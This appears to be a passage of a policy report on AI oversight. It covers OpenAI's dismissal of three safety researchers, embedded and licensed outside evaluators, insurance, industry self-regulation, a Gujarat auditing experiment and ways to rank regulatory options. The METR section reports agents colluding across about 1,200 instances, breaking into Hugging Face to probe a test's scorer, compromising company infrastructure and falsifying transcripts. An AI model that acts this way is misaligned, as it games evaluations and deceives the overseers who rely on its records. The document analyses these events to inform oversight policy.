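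On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

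The three believe that OpenAI punished them for pressing for safety or for working with outsiders. Each described a different conversation:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced. He thinks the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor agents.
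- Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. He told the Journal that he had removed company secrets from his proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. He called his dismissal pretextual.
- Wang, who had campaigned for slowing the development of the most advanced models, said that OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed that access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she said, and reported it immediately without sharing its contents.

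In a joint letter, the safety researchers fired by OpenAI denied leaking to The Information and wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They addressed the letter to OpenAI's board members and to bodies including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Greenblatt also denies being the source of the leak.

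OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it described "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter covered. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's email access in itself.

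OpenAI said that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. It said that spirited and highly critical debates about safety happen there every day. It also said that it generally keeps employment matters private and did not think a public exchange would settle anything. It said it agreed with the letter's recommendations to preserve monitorability and bring in outside assessors.

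### What is not established

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the three mishandled or explained the further breach of trust. Nobody has publicly shown that any of them gave confidential material to an outsider, or publicly identified The Information's source. The deleted messages might have settled some of these questions in either side's favor. Korbak described automatic deletion as a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, so it is weak evidence of wrongdoing, but it may also leave the three unable to prove what they wrote.

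OpenAI may have a good reason for its silence. A company may owe former employees some privacy, and describing a leaked secret can leak it again. Companies also normally guard their model designs. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff almost as much access as an employee has, but it asks its employees not to share model architectures with them.

But some details fit the researchers' suspicion. OpenAI gave them different reasons on the same afternoon, all three had been prominent internal advocates of the same cause, and by their account none received a written explanation. Both sides may be partly right. Managers may have sincerely believed that the three broke the rules, but been less forgiving than with employees who caused less trouble. OpenAI could describe such a decision as unrelated to safety advocacy, and the people who made it might believe that.

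The lawmakers asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI is not legally required to answer a letter from members of the minority party.

### Which arrangement would have changed the case?

Delegated approval would probably have changed little, because METR is not a regulator and Balesni's and Wang's campaigning would have fallen outside any delegate's duties. If Korbak had been certifying tests for a regulator under rules like those of the 2020 aviation law, OpenAI would have risked a penalty for interfering.

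A reporting officer would have given the three someone to take their worries to. Under a rule like the British one, by which a report does not breach confidentiality, they could have described a secret model design to the officer in full, and the officer could have passed it to the government, without any of them needing Signal. However, the statute would have to list a serious loss of monitorability as reportable, because the three opposed proposals for future designs, not an incident that had already happened. The officer also could not have saved their jobs unless the law required the company to report and justify dismissing safety staff.

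Whistleblower law comes closest to protecting such staff, and SB 53 already applied. Balesni had discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and Korbak had raised concerns inside the company. If a court accepted that they had warned people with the power to act about a catastrophic risk, the three would only need to show that the warnings contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to produce strong evidence for its own account of the dismissals, which it has so far declined to do in public. Its lawyers could argue that a proposal for the industry is a policy opinion and not a report of danger, and they might win. The federal bill would make that defence harder because it sets a lower threshold for danger.

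Neither law protects employees who share information with outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood, which is apparently the conduct OpenAI objected to most, because neither lists these evaluators among the people who may receive a report. An employee can safely report a dangerous design to California's attorney general, but not to the outside researcher most likely to understand it. A legislature could fix this by adding government-approved evaluators to the lists, provided they accept the same duties of secrecy as officials. Without that change, a developer can invite an evaluator in and still dismiss an employee for helping it too much.

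### What each costs in trust

Safety researchers do their best work when colleagues tell them about problems early and informally. Any formal duty to the state puts some of these conversations at risk.

Delegated approval probably has the most serious drawbacks, because it gives a working engineer two roles that colleagues cannot easily separate. Colleagues will sometimes say less in design meetings when one of the engineers present also signs approvals for the regulator. If that engineer responds by becoming more accommodating, the company will still trust them, but the public loses the protection that the approval was meant to provide. This is roughly what the House committee described at Boeing.

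With a reporting officer, everyone knows who has the duty to report. Employees can talk freely to one another and decide when to involve the officer, and nobody regards a report as a personal betrayal. However, British law makes it a crime to tip off the subject of a report. A similar rule at a developer, where the subject might be the research director, would seriously damage trust among colleagues. An AI law would do better to let officers tell the company what they had reported, except where that could lead someone to destroy evidence. The prospect of prison might also deter some of the few people qualified for the job.

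Legal protection for whistleblowers hardly affects daily work, since most employees will never use it. Its main drawback is that managers who fear disclosure may restrict access to sensitive designs and exclude safety researchers. Companies already have commercial reasons to restrict access, as OpenAI's secrecy about model architectures shows.

Dismissals damage trust too. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. This is one side's account, but the fear would be reasonable whatever the truth about the three, because employees can't reliably follow a rule that nobody has explained to them. In a passage of their letter quoted by the blog thezvi, they asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. A government could require every developer to do so in writing, and to give any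 safety employee it dismisses a written reason that a regulator can read. This would reveal no secrets to the public, and a company with good grounds for a dismissal would lose very little.

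## Can outside evaluators stand between the government and the developer?

A developer cannot dismiss an outside evaluator the way OpenAI dismissed its three researchers, but an evaluator that hopes for more work, or even just more access, knows that the developer can decide not to invite it back.

Outside evaluators appeal to governments because they can provide a competent check on the developer without officials having to hire a hundred supervisors. How far a government can rely on the results depends mostly on who chooses the evaluator, who pays it, and what happens when it finds something wrong. The main designs differ on these points.

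| | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who sets the standard | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator invited by the developer** | The developer | The developer, or the evaluator's own donors | The two sides agree on a scope | The developer decides |
| **Licensed private verifier** | Usually the developer, from those the state has licensed | Usually the developer | The state sets the outcomes and the verifier designs the tests | The developer may lose a certificate and the legal benefits attached to it |
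| **Industry body under a regulator** | Nobody, because membership is compulsory | Members, through fees | The body, with the regulator's approval | A fine, a suspension or a ban |
| **Insurer** | The developer, if an insurer will cover it | The developer, through premiums | The insurer, as a condition of cover | The premium rises or the cover ends |

### Evaluators that the developer invites

Until autumn 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested nearly finished models on the developer's timetable. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra but got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

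Embedded evaluators should learn more, because they can watch a model during training and question the people building it. Dario Amodei promised on 12 September to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outsiders "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its first choice six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of work. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, 20 times the budget of the US government's testing centre.

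Accenture was already a business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint group to help large firms adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) expected about 30,000 Accenture staff to receive training on it. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is also at Accenture.

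On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's conditions. AI developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or pay it in a way that depends on its findings. Accenture has other significant business with Anthropic. Faculty's staff may well do honest work, but a report that drove customers away from Claude would hurt their colleagues who help those customers adopt it. A favourable report from Faculty will therefore persuade fewer people than the same report from a firm that has no other business with Anthropic.

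Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR itself has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

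### Who decides what the public reads?

Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". In October, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both been seeking strict control over publication as recently as the 5th. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

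Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports. If Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, counts as new, Anthropic can approve its reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it removes confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

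The companies' worry about secrets is genuine, but sometimes the secret is itself what makes a model dangerous. For example, an evaluator who can't mention a design that hides a model's reasoning can't explain why the model is hard to monitor.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports.
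- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A second, broader study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two sides agreeing its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. A longer study planned for early 2027 would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.
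- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

This is more access than most outsiders have ever had, but much less than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen over time. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, thinks the company is quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

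The publication terms are better than the October reports suggested. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals weaken its case. But Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, although Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. A tester who privately described pressure to hurry an evaluation might therefore help Apollo know where to look, but the public might never read the account.

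None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. A state enforcing SB 53 would probably most like to know whether it does.

### What METR learned inside OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much inside access can change what outsiders know. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

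About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI first reported that its agents broke in to steal the answers to a test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so better protection for the answers might not have stopped them.

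METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications were small, but transcripts are the main evidence that a developer's monitors, an outside investigator or a government supervisor would read after an incident.

OpenAI chose the dates METR would investigate and excluded OpenAI's agents' later compromise of the company's own infrastructure, earlier incidents in training, and the repairs it planned. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

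METR's researchers were originally going to have two days. OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, and they got the most complete set of transcripts only for the last visit. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the team learned only on the final day how the agents had organised themselves. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but it was free to refuse them, and METR's public account would then have been much less accurate.

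The researchers could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had AI models read most of them. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said these models were "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. More time would have let people check more of the work.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the compromise of OpenAI's own systems was probably more important than what METR was allowed to study. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has tested that allegation yet. If it is even roughly right, METR's report covers only a small part of the problem, though it covers that part very well.

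METR's researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they wrote that this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have faced this pressure, because they would not have needed an invitation.

The terms also vary between evaluations. In a separate exercise that summer, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system and gave the company a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two organisations could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. A government that wants the full report needs a legal right to it.

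### Verifiers that the state licenses

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed giving evaluators a legal role through regulatory markets, in which governments would require AI developers to buy oversight from competing private regulators. Dean Ball has proposed a voluntary version called private governance, in which developers that join would gain protection from lawsuits over what users do with their models. Fathom, a non-profit, has turned Ball's idea into model legislation.

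In most of these proposals, the private body is called an independent verification organisation, and the process is roughly as follows:

1. A legislature or agency sets the outcome it wants, such as a low risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon.
2. The agency licenses private organisations with the expertise to check for it.
3. A developer picks one of them and pays it.
4. The verifier writes technical criteria, tests the models and examines the company's safeguards.
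5. A developer that passes gets a certificate, which may help it in court or be a condition of releasing a model.
6. The agency can withdraw the licence of a verifier that does poor work.

Supporters argue that private verifiers would keep technical standards more current than legislators could, because they can pay competitive salaries. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says the main advantage is that different organisations build the model, test it and set the standard. A verifier can also test the product itself, whereas an official enforcing SB 53 mostly learns whether a company did what it said it would.

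AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier that fails a developer risks losing a customer, and there are very few frontier developers to replace it. If the market consisted of five developers of similar size, even a verifier that certified all of them would lose a fifth of its income by losing one. A developer that expected to fail could also look for a more lenient verifier, so verifiers might compete on leniency as well as skill.

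The threat of losing a licence is meant to prevent this. Under Ball's proposal, the agency can decertify a private body when a member's safety fails, and every other member loses its legal protection too. Careful developers would therefore have good reason to avoid a lax body. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, replies that the threat is weak in a small body because few peers can apply pressure.

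He also argues that to detect a verifier's bad work, the agency would have to run tests itself, duplicating the verifier's work. This seems too pessimistic, since the agency could repeat a small sample of the tests. But even a sample requires some officials who can test a frontier model.

An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) supports licensed verifiers by comparing AI with other industries. It points out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its aircraft are ready to fly, and that public companies don't decide whether their accounts deserve a clean audit. Both comparisons are less reassuring than they sound, because Boeing's own employees handled most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX, and public companies choose and pay their auditors.

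### The bills and laws so far

Laws on licensed verifiers have so far mostly made verification available to developers without requiring it. NPR reported around the end of September that no law requires developers to undergo outside evaluation. The EU AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require them to.

**California's SB 813** became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), although AI Frontiers describes it as having failed. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* calls it potentially the first state framework specifically for a network of independent AI evaluators. In the version a State Assembly committee analysed before the final amendments, a state agency would designate auditors with demonstrated expertise, who could check whether a model complies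 with state law or meets an "advanced safety standard". Earlier versions also offered developers protection from lawsuits, the provision most likely to lead companies to seek out lenient auditors.

**California's AB 1405**, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. A register would make a pattern of bad audits easier to spot, but it would not stop a developer from choosing a friendly auditor.

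Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers in a pilot lasting several years. A certificate would help a company in court but not fully protect it. This seems a sensible way to test the idea.

Illinois has taken a different approach. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* groups the state's law with California's and New York's, which require developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. The writer, who works at Fathom, argues that such laws leave developers "grading their own homework".

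**The federal FRONTIER Act**, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would go furthest. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. This requirement would reach careless developers that voluntary schemes miss. But under these frameworks, as AI Frontiers describes them, developers would still typically choose and pay their verifiers.

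### Would an insurer be stricter?

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. A developer would need cover before releasing a model, and the insurer would have to pay if the model did serious harm. The insurer would therefore have good reason to inspect developers carefully and charge careless ones more.

The idea depends on making developers liable for harm. In 2025 the Institute for Law & AI, in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argued that liability grows automatically with the risk and lets companies, which often know best, decide how to reduce it. Officials don't have to predict which safeguard will be needed next year.

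Insurance works less well for the largest disasters, because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. Thomas notes that America's private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million. Suppose an AI developer has a policy of that size and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $500,000. A safeguard that halved the risk would save society $50 million a year and the insurer $250,000, less than the salary of one good safety researcher. The insurer would have little reason to insist on it. The developer might not care enough either, since owing $10 billion could bankrupt it just as owing $100 billion could.

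Insurers also need records of past losses to set prices, and few exist for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers are instead excluding AI from their policies. It recommends a federal database of incidents and a government backstop for catastrophic losses that hit many policyholders at once. A backstop would make cover easier to buy, but insurers have less reason to inspect as the government takes on more of the loss.

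Cybersecurity insurance offers modest encouragement. Thomas writes that insurers have recently made their customers safer, after decades of failing to, mainly by insisting on basic measures such as prompt software updates. An AI insurer could probably do the same for ordinary security failures, including agents that break into other companies' systems. It would be less useful for judging whether a new model could fool its monitors, because there is no claims history or agreed best practice for that question.

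Developers could also insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which each company bears part of the cost of its peers' catastrophic failures and so has reason to watch them. Many large American law firms already share risk through insurers they jointly own. Rival developers may understand each other's technology better than any insurance company does, though they would be reluctant to let a competitor's experts examine their own closely.

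### An industry body with legal powers

Thomas would have developers regulate each other. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. A firm cannot trade securities for customers without joining. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees. It can inspect members, fine them, suspend them or ban them permanently.

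The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA and approves its major rules after public comment. Minor changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A member can appeal a punishment within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally in federal court.

For AI, Congress would create a new agency and make every large developer join a similar body. Thomas suggests the Frontier Model Forum, an association most leading developers have already joined. Each member would have a board seat, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. If a model scored too high on a test of biological risk, for instance, its developer would have to run further tests before release. The body could suspend the model if the developer skipped them, and the agency could go to court if the body did nothing.

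Licensed verifiers mostly don't address the competitive pressure behind Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. A rule from this body that bound every developer would reduce that pressure, and a law could let rivals agree on such a rule without breaking competition law. Safety staff could also help write the rules, which would give the body the technical knowledge that officials lack.

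Developers could agree on easy rules. An equal standard stops one company from undercutting another, but every member would save money if that standard were low. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members, so a few companies could dominate the discussion more easily than any brokerage dominates FINRA. He answers that independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene would limit the danger, and that the agency could watch a dozen companies more closely than the SEC watches thousands. That is a fair answer, but it requires a competent agency, and relying on developers' superior knowledge was supposed to reduce the need for one.

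### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid its auditors

The argument about who should choose and pay an evaluator has been mostly theoretical, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested it. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these rules for some factories and compared those factories with the rest (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

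The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers chose 233 of them at random to have audits under new rules:

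- The plant no longer chose its auditor. The scheme assigned one at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant could not reward a good report or withhold money after a bad one.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and the auditors knew that this would happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

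Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules, and the difference held when the researchers compared reports by the same auditor. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than individual honesty.

Emissions also fell at plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, across the air and water pollutants that the researchers measured. If pollution followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator could now identify them and kept its harshest penalties for them.

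Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they could not tell how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might get much less than the full effect. Still, few studies in this field randomly assign firms to different rules, and this one measured both honesty and harm. It is strong evidence that letting a firm choose and pay its auditor can corrupt the audit, even when every auditor is licensed.

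No AI scheme has all of Gujarat's features.

| | Developer's own evaluators | Licensed verifiers | Industry body | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Someone else picks the evaluator** | No | Usually no | Yes, if the body does the audits | No |
| **A common fund pays** | No, though METR uses its own money | Usually no | Yes | No |
| **Someone repeats a sample of the tests** | Not required | Only if the agency can run them | Only if the agency can run them | Not required |
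| **The evaluator gains from accuracy** | Only through its reputation | Partly, because it could lose its licence | Not directly | Yes, up to the policy limit |

A common fund would be the easiest feature to add. Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or public money, and it expects to spend heavily on evaluation anyway. Developers could pay into the fund in proportion to their revenue. The fund could also cover the evaluators' computing, so they wouldn't need free credits from the companies they examine.

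Random assignment is harder because there are few qualified evaluators and they specialise. A biology team, for example, would be a poor choice to study how a model hides its reasoning. Developers would also object to an evaluator moving between rivals, and Reuters reports that developers have discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. A lottery among three or four suitable teams, with a fixed waiting period before a team moved to a competitor, might be the most that the industry could support at present. Alternatively, a government agency could choose the evaluator, which would also take the choice away from the developer.

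Tests of AI models could be easier to repeat than tests of factory emissions. Emissions change from week to week, so an honest auditor and an honest engineer may get different readings. A second team can run the same test under the same conditions on a saved copy of a model, because the copy doesn't change. CAISSI could do this for a small sample of results even on its present budget. Repeating tests would not reveal whether executives had overruled their testers, however. To investigate that, evaluators would need documents and interviews, and the people interviewed would need some protection.

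Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish a plant or shut it down. OpenAI's evaluators report to OpenAI and, after redactions, to the public. Their findings can embarrass or persuade the company, but no official has to read them.

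## Can the options be ranked from weakest to strongest?

A minister choosing between these options would probably want them ranked from weakest to strongest. Britain's 2002 Green Paper listed its options for private military companies in roughly descending order of strength, from a ban to a voluntary code. With an agreed ranking, a government could start with one of the weaker options, move to stronger ones if a developer behaved badly, and tell the developer in advance what to expect.

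Scholars and officials have produced several such rankings, mostly outside AI. They work well for some purposes, but they don't all use the same criterion.

### The enforcement pyramid

Legal scholar Ian Ayres and criminologist John Braithwaite set out the enforcement pyramid in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. A regulator starts at the base by explaining a rule to a firm and trying to persuade it to comply. According to *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), if that fails, the regulator moves up to warning letters and civil penalties, and finally to prosecution or taking away the firm's licence. Gunningham (2023) adds that the regulator moves back down when the firm responds well.

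The pyramid narrows towards the top because regulators should use the methods at the base most often. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation*, a page on his website, that firms cooperate more readily at the base when they know the regulator can use "the tough stuff" higher up.

He describes the methods at the base as less coercive, less interventionist and cheaper. Those qualities often go together, but not always. The Commerce Department's directive on Fable 5 was about as coercive as regulation can be, yet it took only one letter. Sending government specialists to help a developer's safety staff would not be coercive, but it could be expensive.

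### The intervention ladder

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health*, a 2007 report from a British advisory body, ranks health policies by how far they intrude on people's freedom. From the bottom, its "intervention ladder" has eight rungs:

1. Do nothing, or just monitor the situation.
2. Provide information, such as a campaign to make people walk more.
3. Enable choice, for instance by building cycle lanes.
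4. Change the default, as when a restaurant serves a healthy side dish unless the customer asks for chips.
5. Offer incentives, such as tax breaks on bicycles for commuting.
6. Use disincentives, such as taxes on cigarettes.
7. Restrict choice, for instance by removing unhealthy ingredients from food.
8. Eliminate choice, as when a state isolates patients with an infectious disease.

A government needs a stronger justification for each higher rung of the ladder. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Council cited in white paper on public health*, the British coalition government drew on the ladder for its public health strategy in England. The council later restated it in *Ethics tools for decision makers*, with measures such as compulsory masks and stay-at-home orders.

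### The "soft nationalization" spectrum

People who write about the "soft nationalization" of AI companies rank measures by how much control the state gains. They predict, without recommending it, that the US government will add controls step by step as its worries about national security grow, rather than take over the companies outright.

Many of the thirteen sets of measures on the list run from mild to severe. Under oversight, a government could monitor a company's data, then inspect its work, then post permanent officials inside it. Under ownership, it could buy a minority stake, acquire a "golden share" with a veto over major decisions, take a majority stake, or buy the whole company.

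The spectrum combines several short scales, and a government can be high on one and low on another. To get a single level, the proponents invent scenarios and label each as low, medium or high government control. In the "low" scenario, foreign governments lure American researchers with enormous salaries. The US government responds by posting liaison officials in AI companies and forbidding some leading researchers to work for foreign organisations or travel to certain countries. A chief executive might call that low control, but a researcher barred from taking a job abroad would probably disagree.

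### What a scale does well

With a published scale, developers know what will happen if they ignore a request, and officials find it harder to single out a company they dislike. Anthropic had no such warning before the Fable 5 shutdown. If officials had published milder steps, such as a written question or a limit on one kind of coding request, Anthropic would have had a chance to satisfy them with less disruption.

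A scale also lets a regulator start with a mild response, which is sensible when most breaches are small or honest mistakes. *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020) states that regulators should seek compliance through the least intrusive response that is possible and acceptable. This requires options between the mildest and the most severe, which the nineteenth-century Comptroller of the Currency lacked.

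Rankings work best when they compare one regulator's possible responses to the same problem at the same firm. Suppose a developer keeps sending its weekly test report to the regulator late. The regulator could phone, send a formal notice, fine the developer for each day of delay, or hold up its next release. Almost everybody would rank those four responses in the same order.

The options for dealing with a developer's safety function differ in who acts, whom they bind and what the government gets from them. Ayres and Braithwaite's book ranks both penalties and regulatory strategies. Its order of strategies, with self-regulation at the base and direct command at the top, is much easier to dispute than its order of penalties.

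Braithwaite has also narrowed his claim that the threat of severe sanctions at the top of the enforcement pyramid keeps firms cooperative at the base. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* draws on research by Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to a regime was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and that nonviolent campaigns did worse when a violent group fought alongside them. Braithwaite concludes that the "benign big gun" fails as a general theory of how to regulate social action.

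Suspending a licence is very different from armed struggle, so this is weak evidence about companies. Short and Toffel's finding that factories kept their promises better without explicit threats is more relevant.

### Ordinal scales and partial orders

Whether the options can form a scale depends on what kind of order they have. *Putting Typologies to Work* (Collier, LaPorte and Seawright, 2012) sets out the main types. An ordinal scale puts all its categories in order but doesn't show how far apart they are. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the winner may have been ahead by a second or an hour. An interval scale has equal steps, like degrees Celsius.

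A partial order ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. For a tenant who cares only about size and rent, a flat that is bigger and cheaper than another is better. If a third flat is bigger than the first but more expensive, she cannot rank those two until she decides how much extra rent the space is worth.

Anyone who builds a scale also has to know what it measures. Collier and colleagues give the example of a scale of public support for a government, with "disaffection" at the bottom. The word could mean a lack of support or active opposition, which are very different.

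"Strong" government action is similarly ambiguous. Officials used a great deal of state control against Anthropic both when they wanted less caution about military use and when they wanted more caution about Fable 5.

### An illustrative score

The scores below are invented to show how a ranking can go wrong. Three options each get a score from 1 to 3 on compulsion (how little choice the developer has), access (how much the government can see) and distance (how independent of the developer the checkers are likely to stay).

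| | Compulsion | Access | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing agreement** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Law requiring a safety plan** | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **Continuous supervision** | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The numbers are debatable but not absurd. A developer can leave a testing agreement but may also show testers unreleased models. Supervisors have legal powers and wide access, but they are vulnerable to capture.

One option clearly ranks above another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. None of the three options ranks above another in this way. The law scores higher than the agreement on compulsion and distance but lower on access. Supervision scores higher than the agreement on compulsion, the same on access and lower on distance. Compared with the law, supervision scores the same on compulsion, higher on access and lower on distance.

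Adding up the scores does not settle the ranking, because the access scores are only ordinal. Level 3 is more access than level 2, but the step from 2 to 3 need not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2. On compulsion and access alone, the law leads the agreement by 5 to 4, but somebody who thinks that testing an unreleased model is worth far more than reading a company's reports could equally well label the access levels 1, 2 and 5.

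| Compulsion plus access | Access levels 1, 2, 3 | Access levels 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing agreement** | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| **Law requiring a safety plan** | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| **Continuous supervision** | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 5 = 8 |

The agreement now scores higher than the law, 6 to 5, although no option's level has changed on either dimension. Supervision comes first under both sets of labels because it is at least as high as the other two options on both dimensions, and no relabelling that keeps the levels in order can change that. A ranking based on totals may therefore reflect the choice of labels, unless it also holds on every dimension.

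Including distance again doesn't settle the ranking, which still changes with the labels. Under the original labels, the law scores 8, supervision 7 and the agreement 6. Under the new labels, supervision scores 9 and the other two score 8 each.

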